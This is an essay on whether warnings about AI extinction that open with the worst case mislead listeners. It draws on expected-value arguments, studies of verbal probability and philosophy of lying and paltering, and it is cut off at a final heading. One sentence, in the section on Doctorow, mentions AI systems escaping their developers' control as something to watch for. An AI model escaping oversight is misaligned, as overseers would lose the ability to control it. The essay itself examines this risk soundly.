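Philosophers have not agreed on a solution. Wilkinson (*In defence of fanaticism*) argues that accepting fanaticism is better than accepting what follows from denying it. Barrett (*In Defence of Moderation*) argues the opposite. Tarsney (*Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, 2026) defends a middle position, that rational people may differ considerably, within limits, in how they treat extreme risks.

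The case for paying attention to a 5% chance of extinction doesn't depend on the answer. The dying person's ticket still has a 5% chance of working after about 3,000 of the 50,000 trades. Gregory Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, suggests that worries about Pascal's mugging shouldn't arise for any risk above one in a million, a threshold 50,000 times lower than 5%. His reason is that people routinely and sensibly guard against risks that small. Pilots practice for jet engine failures, which happen about once in 400,000 flight hours, and astronomers track asteroids even though the chance of a planet-killing collision this century is around one in a million or less.

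The blogger Ozy Brennan makes a similar case in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*. Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely extinction was within a decade, and they gave answers like 10%, 20% or 50%, with an occasional 99%. None gave a tiny number and then argued that it mattered because so many future lives were at stake. Brennan's own guess is about 1%, which is still too large to dismiss, since roughly the same share of people have red hair.

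Lewis and Brennan are right about the baseline risk, but the story of the coin shows that the effect of the proposed action must also be large enough to take seriously. Shulman and Thornley assume a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand, which easily passes Lewis's test. Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, doesn't pass. A speaker who relies on reductions that small needs an answer to Pascal's mugging, but one who says that governments could cut a 5% risk to 4% does not.

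### Doctorow's version

The writer Cory Doctorow compared fear of superintelligence with Pascal's wager after appearing on a panel in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio. According to Doctorow's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (Pluralistic, 2026), Bengio insisted several times that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing horrible things made it wildly irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow sees no point at which believers would have to admit they were wrong, and asks, "how do you know when you've lost?" He notes that the world has already spent more than $1.4 trillion on AI without producing a machine god, yet OpenAI's Sam Altman wants another $2 trillion to $3 trillion and Elon Musk talks of surrounding the sun with solar collectors.

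The money in this example is for building AI, so it doesn't measure the cost of being careful. Someone who thinks superintelligence is dangerous would welcome less of that spending. Doctorow also believes that current methods won't lead to intelligence, and someone who puts the probability near zero can reject the argument without appealing to Pascal. He and Bengio disagree mostly about how large that probability is.

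Still, Doctorow's question is fair to ask of anyone who warns of extinction without giving a date. If the catastrophe hasn't happened by 2040, the speaker can say it is still coming. A deadline helps, but nothing happening by then wouldn't disprove a 5% forecast, since the speaker thought that was the most likely outcome. Before the deadline, people can only check intermediate claims, such as how capable AI systems will become and how often they will escape their developers' control.

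Doctorow also complains that the wager draws attention from existing harms, such as surveillance, lost jobs and the power of large corporations. He therefore proposes a deal to Bengio, who wants to build AI as an international public good. They would build international public goods now to replace the American platforms that other countries depend on, and use the same skills against superintelligence later if it turns out to be a threat.

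The deal is attractive because a precaution that is worthwhile even if the catastrophe never comes is unlikely to be wasted. Shulman and Thornley make a similar argument about pandemics. By one estimate COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so the precautions they recommend would be worth the money just for preventing another pandemic of that size. But many AI proposals have no such additional benefit. For example, a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence is hard to justify to someone who is sure that superintelligence is impossible.

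### When the first factor is a guess

No one has observed AI causing an extinction, so the 5% in the example is a judgment, and people disagree about how much to trust such judgments. Multiplying it by the exact-looking figure of 8.3 billion doesn't make it more reliable.

Extinction still has a higher expected death toll than the smaller disaster if its true probability is ten times lower, but not if it is a hundred times lower. At 0.5%, extinction accounts for 41.5 million expected deaths, against 5 million for the smaller disaster. At 0.05%, it accounts for 4.15 million. An estimate made by multiplying several uncertain factors could easily be off by a factor of a hundred. A reader of Lewis's essay, trying to work out whether a year of safety research would prevent a catastrophe, described having five such factors, each uncertain by a factor of ten.

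The errors may also tend toward overestimation. Brennan describes the optimizer's curse, which affects anyone who compares many options and picks the one that looks best. That option probably looks best partly because of errors in its favor, and these errors can be larger when the estimates are more speculative. Someone who surveys every possible danger and chooses the one with the highest expected harm should suspect that they have overestimated that harm.

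Some readers of Lewis's essay took this as a reason to treat poorly grounded probabilities differently. One argued that even a one-in-a-trillion chance can be worth acting on if good astronomical data support it, while an invented probability deserves a heavy discount. Lewis agreed about the discount but would apply it to the estimate itself, then treat the result like any other probability. This seems the better approach, because the skeptic then has to say how low the probability should go. Another reader suggested watching how an estimate changes under scrutiny. If a minute of argument lowers it from 1% to 0.1%, and another minute lowers it to 0.01%, it is reasonable to expect further falls and act on the probable final estimate.

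### The price of precaution

A precaution against a danger with a 5% chance of happening will turn out to be unneeded 95% of the time, but that doesn't make it a mistake, just as buying fire insurance isn't a mistake when the house doesn't burn down. Brennan points out that opponents of environmental rules used uncertainty to argue for delay on acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, and that waiting for certainty about the climate let serious damage occur. Based on a credence of about 1%, Brennan would make it illegal to deploy advanced AI unless somebody can verify that it is aligned.

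Whether that is worth it depends on how long the rule would delay useful AI. Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent all of them from its first day, and that delaying it would remove the risk of extinction completely. A 1% chance of extinction means 83 million expected deaths, so if we simply count the lives of people now alive, a delay of up to about 16 months would be worthwhile. The limit rises to almost seven years at 5% and more than 33 years at 25%.

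These limits are far too simplified to guide policy. They would be much longer if superintelligence saved fewer lives or if future generations counted, and shorter if the delay removed only part of the risk. But they show why the exact credence matters even to people who agree that extinction would be the worst possible outcome. Research and testing are cheap enough to be worthwhile at a credence of 1%, while a long halt to AI development might be worthwhile only at a much higher one.

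### What the argument justifies

A person who thinks extinction is unlikely can still have excellent reasons to spend a career trying to prevent it and to give a public talk about it. The expected-value argument gives those reasons if the probability isn't tiny and people can do something useful about it. It makes a weaker case for prioritizing extinction over other existential catastrophes or over mass death.

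The argument doesn't justify letting people think extinction is likely. It was meant to work at 5%, and a speaker who can persuade people only if they think the risk is 50% is relying on a premise the speaker doesn't believe. By the same simple count of lives, a listener who mistakes the speaker's 5% for 50% would also accept a delay of up to 67 years, when the speaker's own credence justifies less than seven.

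## What do people infer when a warning leads with the worst case?

When a talk opens with extinction, listeners may conclude that the speaker expects it, or only that the speaker considers nothing else as serious. Linguists call such implied meanings implicatures. Both conclusions assume that speakers begin with what matters most. But an outcome can matter because it is likely or because so much is at stake, and listeners can't tell which from the order of the talk.

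Knowing the purpose of a talk helps people tell whether the speaker expects the danger it starts with. A weather forecaster who starts with rain expects it, but passengers understand that a flight attendant who starts with loss of cabin pressure doesn't, because they know what a safety briefing is for. A talk on AI is harder to interpret because the speaker could be making a forecast, giving a safety briefing, or doing some of each.

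Speakers may also lead with an outcome because they think the audience underestimates its probability. Teigen (2022) reviews decades of psychological research in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* and reports that speakers tend to choose phrases that point toward an event, such as "possible", when the other person's estimate seems too low, and phrases that point away from it, such as "not certain", when the estimate seems too high. A researcher who puts extinction at 10% and suspects that the audience puts it at zero therefore has a good reason to start with extinction, even though they think it unlikely.

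### A model of the listener

A small calculation shows how a sensible listener could end up with a false belief about the speaker. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose that before the talk, the listener thinks the speaker's credence in extinction is equally likely to be 10% or 70%, so their best guess is the average, 40%. The listener also thinks there is a 60% chance that this speaker leads with what they expect, and a 40% chance that they lead with the worst serious possibility.

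A speaker at 70% would open with extinction in either case. A speaker at 10% would do so only if they lead with the worst possibility, which the listener considers 40% likely. When the talk opens with extinction, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(70\% \mid \text{extinction first}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 0.71$$

The listener's estimate of the speaker's credence rises to about 0.71 × 70% + 0.29 × 10%, or 53%. If the speaker's real credence is 10%, the opening has moved that estimate 13 percentage points further from the truth, even though the speaker said nothing false and the listener made no mistake in reasoning.

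The size of the shift depends on how likely the listener thinks it is that the speaker selects by stakes.

| Chance that the speaker leads with the worst case, in the listener's view | Best guess before the talk | Best guess after hearing extinction first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 70% |
| 40% | 40% | 53% |
| 80% | 40% | 43% |
| 100% | 40% | 40% |

In the last row, the listener knows the speaker chose the opening scenario for its stakes, so the listener can't infer the speaker's credence from it. Critics of leading with the worst case think real audiences are near the top of this table, and defenders think they are near the bottom.

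Even in the last row, though, the listener overestimates the credence of a speaker who is really at 10%. In the 40% row, 30 of the 43 points of error were there before the talk began, because the listener already thought that people who warn about AI might well be at 70%. The opening added the other 13 points. For a more skeptical listener, who gave only a 10% chance to the speaker being at 70%, the same opening would add 7 points, raising the best guess from 16% to 23%.

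The speaker's exact words matter too. Someone at 70% could have said "AI will probably kill everyone", so a listener who hears only "AI could kill everyone" has some reason to think the speaker is less sure. Suppose speakers at 70% say "could" half the time and "will probably" the other half, while speakers at 10% always say "could". A warning that opens with "could" then raises the listener's best guess only from 40% to 43%. Teigen describes similar reasoning about climate forecasts. People who hear "at least 1.5 degrees" expect a figure close to 1.5, because a speaker who expected a much larger rise would have named a higher number.

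This listener is guessing the speaker's credence, which is separate from the listener's own. A person can conclude that a speaker puts the risk at 53%, or even 90%, and still think the real risk is close to zero. The critics' charge concerns what listeners infer about the speaker, but most experiments measure what people think about the risk itself.

### What people mean by "can"

When ordinary people explain why something is risky, they usually focus on how bad the outcome could be. *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025* (Teigen, 2025), a lecture looking back on his career, describes a study in which people discussed the dangers of activities such as mountain climbing and drinking. They always mentioned how bad the consequences were, but they mentioned probability or frequency in fewer than 10% to 15% of cases. Instead they used the word "can", as in "a climber can fall and be killed".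 Someone who warns that AI can kill everyone is explaining risk in the same way, and an audience that also talks this way should recognize it.

People also use "can" and "possible" for the top of a range. Teigen once told a class about a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. When he asked the students to complete the sentence "In this lottery, it is possible to win...", 80% wrote $1,000. They gave the same answer when he changed "possible" to "almost impossible".

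*It can become 5 °C warmer* (Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle, 2018) reports five experiments with projections of global warming, sea-level rise and other climate-related issues. Participants used "can" for the highest values in a projection, however probable those values were, which psychologists call the extremity effect. But they believed that outcomes that "can" happen had a substantial chance of happening. The pattern held in Norwegian and English, and for "could", "may" and "possible".

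A companion study suggests how large the gap is. Juanchich and Sirota (2017), in *How much will the sea level rise?*, showed Americans a bar chart of projections in which the sea rises by 10 to 18 inches by 2100. Participants completed a sentence about the rise and then judged the likelihood of the rise they had named. One group of 93 completed low-probability sentences, and another of 98 completed medium-probability ones. The results below are for participants whose sentence expressed the probability with only a word, without percentages.

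| Word in the sentence | Chose a value at or beyond the ends of the range | Average share of projections with the chosen value | Average judged chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" | 90% | 5% | 25% |
| "Possible" | 47% | 25% | 58% |

Participants who believed more strongly in climate change were no more likely to choose extreme values. This suggests that the habit comes from how people use language rather than from a wish to alarm others.

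The gap in the last two columns probably doesn't arise because people take a predicted amount to mean "at least" that amount. If "the sea could rise 14 inches" means at least 14 inches, many more projections fit it. The rises that people called "possible" would then have an average chance of 50%, so judging them 58% likely would be only a small overestimate. But Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023), in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)*, found that only a minority of participants read predictions as upper or lower limits, and those who did gave no higher probabilities than the rest. The explanation helps even less with extinction, because no outcome could kill more people.

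The same paper reports a limit to the extremity effect. Earlier experiments had supplied the probability word and asked people to fill in only the outcome. When 114 British adults could choose both, only 15% of their usable sentences named an extreme value. Most people predicted the most common outcome but still overestimated its chances. In later experiments, participants thought extreme and mid-range predictions were equally correct, but found the mid-range ones more useful and the extreme ones more interesting.

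Together, these results suggest that people usually name the most likely outcome when making a free prediction, but go straight to the worst one when explaining why something is dangerous. So when a talk on AI leads with extinction, ordinary usage supports inferring that the speaker expects it if the audience takes the talk as a forecast, but not if they take it as an explanation of a danger.

A speaker who tries to correct the impression by adding that extinction is "unlikely" may cause the opposite error. In an experiment from *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, participants saw a graph of sea-level projections and chose a rise that was "unlikely". Most picked a figure outside the range that the climate models projected. This was uncommon when the wording was "a small probability". If audiences interpret warnings about AI in the same way, "extinction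 is unlikely" could lead them to think that no serious estimate includes it, and saying "there is a small probability of extinction" would avoid this.

### When bad news sounds softened

A listener who hears "could" and infers "probably not" assumes that the speaker chose the word for accuracy. But people sometimes choose a weak word to be kind, and listeners know this. Few people would take comfort in the word "possibly" if they were told that their bad breath was "possibly" the reason others avoid them.

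Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, used this idea to explain the severity effect, the tendency to hear a higher probability in the same vague word when the outcome is worse. They asked 810 adults in France to imagine their family doctor telling them they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and also that they would "possibly" suffer from deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France. Participants then rated how well each figure from 10% to 100% matched the probability the doctor had in mind.

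| Why the doctor said "possibly", in the participant's view | Best-matching probability for insomnia | Best-matching probability for deafness |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor wasn't sure | 57% | 55% |
| The doctor was being tactful | 71% | 74% |
| All participants | 59% | 67% |

Across all participants, deafness was judged eight points more likely than insomnia, a small effect (*d* = 0.23). Perceived tact accounts for the difference. About 60% of participants thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness, compared with 17% for insomnia. The 295 people who thought the doctor was simply unsure about both conditions gave them almost identical probabilities.

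Vagueness had a much larger effect than severity in this experiment. Participants took "possibly" to mean 59% even for insomnia, which had an incidence of about 4% a year. The answer scale began at 10%, which may have raised the figures a little. Even so, a speaker who thinks an outcome has a 10% chance and says it will "possibly" happen will probably lead listeners to greatly overestimate that chance, whether the outcome is mild or terrible.

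How far the severity effect extends to warnings about AI depends on how the audience sees the speaker. A doctor has a reason to soften bad news, whereas a campaigner has a reason to make it sound worse, so a suspicious listener may adjust the campaigner's stated probability downward. Some listeners will suspect an AI company's employee of playing down the danger for the company's sake, and others will suspect the employee of exaggerating the power of its products. Teigen notes that politeness calls for mild language, while alerting the public to a severe hazard may call for strong language. He concludes, citing Harris and Corner (2011) among other studies, that the meaning of a vague term changes with the setting.

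*A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* notes that almost all of the early research on this subject examined hearers rather than speakers. That research therefore shows that listeners expect speakers to soften bad news, but provides much less evidence of how often speakers do.

### Fear that ignores the odds

Emphasis may also change how people feel and act without changing their probability estimates. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that when an outcome stirs strong emotions, people show "probability neglect," focusing on the worst that could happen and paying little attention to how likely it is. In experiments published in 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee found that changes in probability affected people's choices less when the outcome stirred strong feelings.

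If this happens with extinction, a 5% chance could frighten an audience almost as much as a 50% chance, even if the listeners knew exactly how likely the speaker thinks extinction is. A critic could then accuse the speaker of making the odds irrelevant to the audience's decision, rather than of misleading them.

Paying special attention to the worst case can be reasonable. Juanchich and colleagues mention that a cancer patient may care more about the best and worst estimates of survival time than about the average. The expected-value argument also gives the worst outcome great weight, but only in proportion to its probability. Someone who gives a 5% chance the same weight as a 50% chance is no longer following that argument.

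Wording alone can change what people recommend. Teigen describes a 1999 experiment about Marianne, a patient considering a new and controversial migraine treatment. Nearly all participants advised her to try it when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when they read that this was "quite uncertain". People generally take both phrases to mean a probability of about 30% to 35%. Among participants who saw only a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

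That experiment involved a helpful treatment, not a catastrophe, so it didn't test the effect of fear. But it shows that a phrase that points toward an outcome can lead people to different decisions than one that points away from it, even if both suggest the same probability. A talk that opens with extinction could therefore lead an audience to support stricter AI laws even if they correctly judge how likely the speaker thinks extinction is.

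### Experiments with messages about AI

The largest experiments on AI warnings test a different worry, that stories about extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. Some read five news headlines with short introductions about existential threats from AI. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

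Headlines about existential threats raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. Both increases remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31 points and was not statistically significant after the correction.

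The evidence that reading about existential threats distracts people from immediate harms was weak. In the second experiment, participants who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after the correction. Ratings showed no such drop in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

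Hoes and Gilardi asked people how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. This wording is a weakness because a participant could give a higher rating after reading the headlines either because extinction now seemed more likely or only because they had learned of a way it could happen. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood within ten years and about impact, but they don't report in the main text how much the headlines changed the perceived likelihood of an existential catastrophe. The clearest positive result is therefore about what people think AI could do, and a speaker who gives extinction a 10% chance can sincerely want an audience to think AI is capable of more.

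The experiments also can't show whether extinction stories draw money or political attention away from other problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' priorities. A legislature has limited time, so one issue can displace another even if no voter cares less about either.

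Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that warnings centered on existential risk have failed to produce sustained public engagement. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp, and don't connect extinction stories to their own lives. In their account, public concern rises when messages deal with nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper's subtitle says it aims at public mobilization, so it is most useful as evidence about what gets people to act.

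If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, leading with extinction is often a poor tactic, but it can still mislead people. A listener may wrongly conclude that the speaker is certain everyone will die, dismiss the speaker as a crank, and underreact to the warning. Research on climate forecasts points to a similar danger. According to Teigen, people appear to trust worst-case scenarios less than forecasts that give the complete range.

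### Who asked about the speaker?

Most of the studies above did not ask people what they thought the speaker believed.

| Study | What participants judged | Does it measure the speaker's perceived credence? |
|---|---|---|
| Teigen and colleagues | How likely it is that a climate outcome that "can" happen will happen | No |
| Juanchich and Sirota | How likely a given rise in sea level is | No |
| Bonnefon and Villejoubert | The probability that the doctor has in mind | Yes, but for illness |
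| Hoes and Gilardi | AI's capability to cause harm, and the likelihood and impact of that harm | No |

In his lecture, Teigen describes another experiment, in which participants did judge the speakers. One forecaster says it is "possible" that the oil price will reach $20, and another says it is "not quite certain" that it will. Two-thirds of participants thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind, even though "not quite certain" draws attention to the chance that the price won't reach $20. When Teigen told a separate group that the price did reach $20, two-thirds of them said the forecaster who said "possible" was more right. At least when comparing two short statements about oil, people can evidently tell the difference between drawing attention to an outcome and thinking it probable.

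The experiments with the doctor and the oil forecasters show that vague words can give listeners a wrong or surprising idea of what a speaker thinks. Neither experiment varied which outcome the speaker mentioned first or how long the speaker spent on it. Participants in the AI experiments were not asked to estimate the credence of the person giving the warning.

An experiment could easily test what credence people infer from a warning that leads with extinction. A researcher who puts extinction at 10% could record two versions of a talk, with the same sentences about extinction at the beginning of one and near the end of the other. Each participant would watch one version, chosen at random, and estimate the speaker's credence. A third group could watch the extinction-first version with an added sentence explaining that the speaker is starting with the worst case, not the most likely one.

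Critics should expect the first group to give higher estimates than the second, and higher than 10%. If the added sentence removed most of the difference, the listener model's explanation would be correct. But if every group estimated the speaker's credence at about 40%, the error would come from the word "could", or from what people already assumed about anyone who warns about AI, and moving extinction to the end of the talk wouldn't correct it.

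## When does a true warning mislead?

If an experiment found that audiences overestimate a speaker's credence after a talk that leads with extinction, it wouldn't show that the speaker had done anything wrong, because people often draw wrong conclusions from careful speakers. Most philosophical work on deception deals with the clearer case of someone who says only true things and hopes to be misunderstood, but it can also help to judge speakers who have no such hope.

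### What speakers convey without saying it

In *Logic and Conversation*, Paul Grice (1975) described conversation as a cooperative effort in which listeners expect a speaker to give enough information, say only what they believe and have evidence for, stay relevant and be clear. When a remark seems to fall short, listeners look for something the speaker believes that would explain it. In Grice's best-known example, a teacher's reference for a philosophy job praises only the student's English and attendance. The reader assumes the teacher knows more and concludes that the student is no good at philosophy.

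A vague answer similarly suggests that the speaker can't be more specific. If someone planning a trip is asked where a friend lives and says "Somewhere in the South of France", they imply that they don't know the town. Someone who says that AI "could" kill everyone likewise implies that they don't know that it will. Because listeners expect relevance, the speaker also implies that the chance is large enough to be worth hearing about. Both implications are true if the speaker's credence in extinction is 10%.

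When a speaker puts extinction first, listeners can't tell whether the speaker considers it the most likely outcome or the worst one. According to Grice, when several explanations fit a remark, the speaker has implied only that one of them is correct. A speaker who gives extinction a 10% chance but considers it the worst outcome has therefore implied something true, and a listener who concludes that the speaker thinks it most likely has inferred more than the speaker implied.

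This is a good defence of leading with extinction, but Grice's account also suggests a reply. His listener reasons that the speaker intends the implied belief, "or is at least willing to allow" it, because the speaker has done nothing to prevent it. Speakers meet that weaker condition if they know which explanation most of the audience will choose and let them choose it. They could easily prevent it by saying "AI could kill everyone, but I think it probably won't", which cancels the implicature without contradicting the warning.

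### Three sentences about extinction

How much a speaker needs to cancel depends on the sentence.

| Sentence | What the speaker asserts | What the speaker suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "AI could kill everyone" | Extinction from AI is possible | The chance is large enough to matter |
| "AI will kill everyone" | Extinction from AI is going to happen | The speaker has good evidence for this |
| "Reducing extinction risk should be a priority" | People ought to work on reducing the risk | The risk is real, and work could reduce it |

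The second sentence is the only one that a speaker with moderate credence can't sincerely assert. Whether saying it would be a lie depends on the definition of lying. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the philosopher Jennifer Saul's 2012 book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*, she defines lying as saying what you believe to be false while vouching for its truth, unless you are using hyperbole or metaphor. A speaker who puts the chance of extinction at 10% presumably believes that AI won't kill everyone, so by Saul's definition, saying that it will would be a lie unless the audience could recognize an exaggeration.

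A speaker who puts the probability of human extinction from AI at 45% may neither believe nor disbelieve that it will happen. If the speaker asserts that it will while hiding their indifference to whether that is true, philosophers call the assertion "bullshit", a term they take from Harry Frankfurt.

The third sentence contains no forecast, so people who put the chance of extinction at 2% and people who put it at 80% can both sincerely assert it. But anyone who thinks AI can't cause extinction could not, because the sentence presupposes that there is a risk to reduce.

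### Is misleading any better than lying?

People have long admired careful evasion. *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* (Barber, 2019) retells the story of Athanasius, who was fleeing by boat when he disguised himself and turned back to meet his pursuers. When they asked whether he had seen Athanasius, he told them that Athanasius was near and that they would soon pass him if they hurried.

In 1997 the philosopher Jonathan Adler set out a Kantian argument that misleading someone without lying is less bad than lying. On this argument, rational people are responsible for the inferences they draw, so a liar is fully responsible for the listener's false belief, while someone who misleads is only partly responsible. Saul answered by comparing two mugging victims, one who keeps to safe streets and one who wanders through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet on display. The second victim helped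 bring about the crime, but the mugger is no less guilty. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews was not fully convinced, because a misled listener has to form the false belief, whereas a mugging victim doesn't have to do anything.

Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, concludes that someone who feels a need to deceive might as well lie, except in special settings. As Barber reconstructs her argument, lying could be worse than misleading only because of its outcome, motive or method, but the outcome and motive can be identical, and the difference in method matters no more than whether a killer uses a gun or a dagger. Barber agrees that lying isn't a special wrong, but thinks method can matter. Asking for a neighbor's bicycle differs from taking it at night, even if the motive and outcome are the same. Barber draws the moral line between expressing something false, in words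 or by insinuation, and merely causing a false belief. Kant's example of the latter was a man who leaves luggage outside his door so that the neighbors will think he is going away.

It is hard to say whether putting extinction first tells people that the speaker expects it or only lets them infer it. A speaker who uses the opening to tell people "this is what I expect" has expressed that expectation, while one who simply starts with the gravest outcome has at most led listeners to infer it.

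Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, defends the traditional view on different grounds. People caught lying lose credibility in everything they say and imply, whereas people caught misleading lose it only in what they imply, so others can still ask them a direct question and trust the answer. Webber's example is a television interview in which Jeremy Paxman asked former British Home Secretary Michael Howard the same yes-or-no question twelve times in two minutes, and Howard dodged it every time rather than lie. Webber adds that if the boy who cried wolf had only hinted at wolves, the villagers could still have believed him when he finally said that one had come.

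By this reasoning, an audience that felt misled by a speaker's emphasis could still believe the speaker's stated probability. But they would have less reason to trust the emphasis next time, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to convey urgency.

Saul, Barber and Webber all discuss deliberate deception, and none of them thinks a true sentence excuses it. A speaker who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and says "could", hoping people will hear "probably will", can't defend the talk by pointing out that every sentence was accurate. Adler's point about shared responsibility is more helpful to a speaker who doesn't want to be misunderstood. Webber objects that listeners have to assume cooperation, so they can't choose whether to draw an implicature. But cooperation doesn't require anyone to conclude that the first outcome mentioned is the most likely, and a listener who does so bears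 more of the responsibility than one who draws the only sensible conclusion.

### Paltering

Psychologists call the deliberate version paltering. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines it as actively using true statements to create a misleading impression. In one of its examples, a recruiter has found only one suitable candidate for a job. While negotiating her salary, the recruiter tells her that more than 100 people applied and that the ten with the strongest credentials got interviews. Both statements are true, but they leave her thinking that someone else could easily take the job.

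Paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, differs from both outright lying, which psychologists call lying by commission, and staying silent, or lying by omission. Suppose a listener asks a speaker who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10%, "So you think we're all going to die?"

| Kind of deception | The speaker's response |
|---|---|
| Lying by omission | Says nothing and moves on |
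| Paltering | "Some leading researchers think exactly that" |
| Lying by commission | "Yes, I do" |

In two pilot studies and six experiments, mostly about negotiation, Rogers and colleagues found that many negotiators would rather palter (mislead with true statements) than lie by commission. Those who paltered thought it more ethical than lying because they had told the truth. The people they deceived, on finding out, judged paltering about as harshly as lying, especially when the misleading statement answered a direct question. Paltering helped negotiators get better terms, but it also made deals more likely to fall through and damaged the negotiators' reputations.

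These results don't refute Webber, who was arguing about how people should judge deception, but they suggest that the public wouldn't make his fine distinction if it felt misled about extinction. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* records who handled the paper's data, because of concerns about research by one of the five authors, Francesca Gino. Three of her co-authors report that she helped collect data only for the second pilot study, and the fourth doesn't know.

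Unlike people who warn about AI, negotiators gain directly from the other side's mistake. A speaker who leads with extinction but would readily state their credence to anyone who asked isn't paltering. Todd Rogers, the lead author, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Deceiving with the truth* (2014) that a palterer "knowingly" leads the listener to a false conclusion. That wording would also cover a speaker who knows the audience will overestimate their credence but doesn't want it to.

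### Faulty emphasis without false belief

Some philosophers think emphasis can be faulty even if nobody ends up with a false belief. In *Prejudice as the Misattribution of Salience* (2021), Jessie Munton argues that people can be prejudiced because of how their information is organized, with some of it coming to mind too easily, even if all of it is true. In *A Woman First and a Philosopher Second* (2023), Ella Whiteley similarly argues that a person can wrong a colleague by consistently paying more attention to her being a woman than to her being a philosopher.

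This criticism could apply to AI warnings even when researchers are completely candid about probabilities. An audience could correctly learn that the researcher puts extinction at 8% and a takeover with survivors at 12%, and still think about AI almost entirely in terms of extinction. They might then judge every proposed law by whether it would keep people alive, without considering whether it would keep people in charge.

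A critic who argues from salience needs a standard for how much attention extinction deserves. Expected value is one such standard, and it favors giving extinction much more attention than its probability alone would suggest. The argument is therefore about priorities, and a critic who wins it has shown that the speaker chose the wrong subject, not that the speaker was dishonest. The argument can also count against messages that barely mention extinction, since an audience that never thinks about a 10% chance of extinction gives it too little attention.

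### Safety cards and captains

An aircraft safety card leads with the worst case without alarming anyone. The airline puts the same card in every seat pocket on every flight, so passengers learn nothing about their own flight from finding one. They also know that planes almost always land safely. If the captain unexpectedly read out the card's instructions for bracing before a crash, the same words would rightly alarm them.

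Most warnings about AI are more like the captain's announcement. The speaker has chosen to give them, and the audience has no record of past superintelligences to compare them with, so people who give talks about extinction can't assume that listeners will treat the talks as routine safety briefings. Such a warning doesn't imply that disaster is likely, because a good captain would warn passengers about a 10% chance of a crash.

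One check is whether the speaker would say the same thing if the probability were a hundred times lower. The airline would still print the safety card. Most researchers who put extinction at 10% would probably not give the same talk at 0.1%, so an audience is right to infer something about their credence from their decision to give it.

### Twenty-two words

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on May 30, 2023, is the best-known warning of extinction from AI. It is 22 words long, with no opening or background section that could hide a qualification. In the first twelve words, it recommends making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and in the other ten it places that risk "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

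According to the statement's preamble, the organizers wanted to make concerns about severe AI risks easier to voice and to make it widely known how many experts "take some of advanced AI's most severe risks seriously". Someone who thinks a risk has a 5% chance of happening can take it seriously. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement, and that the statement did not specify what the risks were or how severe the signatories thought they were.

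The best defence of the statement is that it ranks a priority without giving a probability. The signatories' estimates varied so widely that no single figure would have been true of them all. The statement also compares the risk from AI to nuclear war. Most people who want governments to prevent nuclear war don't think it is more likely than not, and a reader who applied the same standard to AI would not conclude that the signatories expected extinction.

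Critics can answer that the organizers should have foreseen a different reading, since most people would learn of the statement from a headline. The New York Times ran "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn", and the BBC ran "Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn". Neither headline is inaccurate, but both present a recommendation as a warning and omit the comparison.

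The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) carried the headline "Top AI Scientists Warn: Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". This went further than the signatories, who had agreed that the two risks deserve similar priority. "On scale with" suggests that the risks are also similar in size, which some signatories may have rejected. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, also told ABC in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority* that AI "poses serious risks of human extinction". This fairly expressed his own view, since his p(doom) was above 80%, but readers could easily take it as every signatory's.

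The criticism is therefore stronger against the publicity than against the statement, though none of these headlines describes extinction as likely. They show that journalists and the center emphasized the danger, but not that the public thought the signatories expected extinction.

### Bruce Schneier's signature

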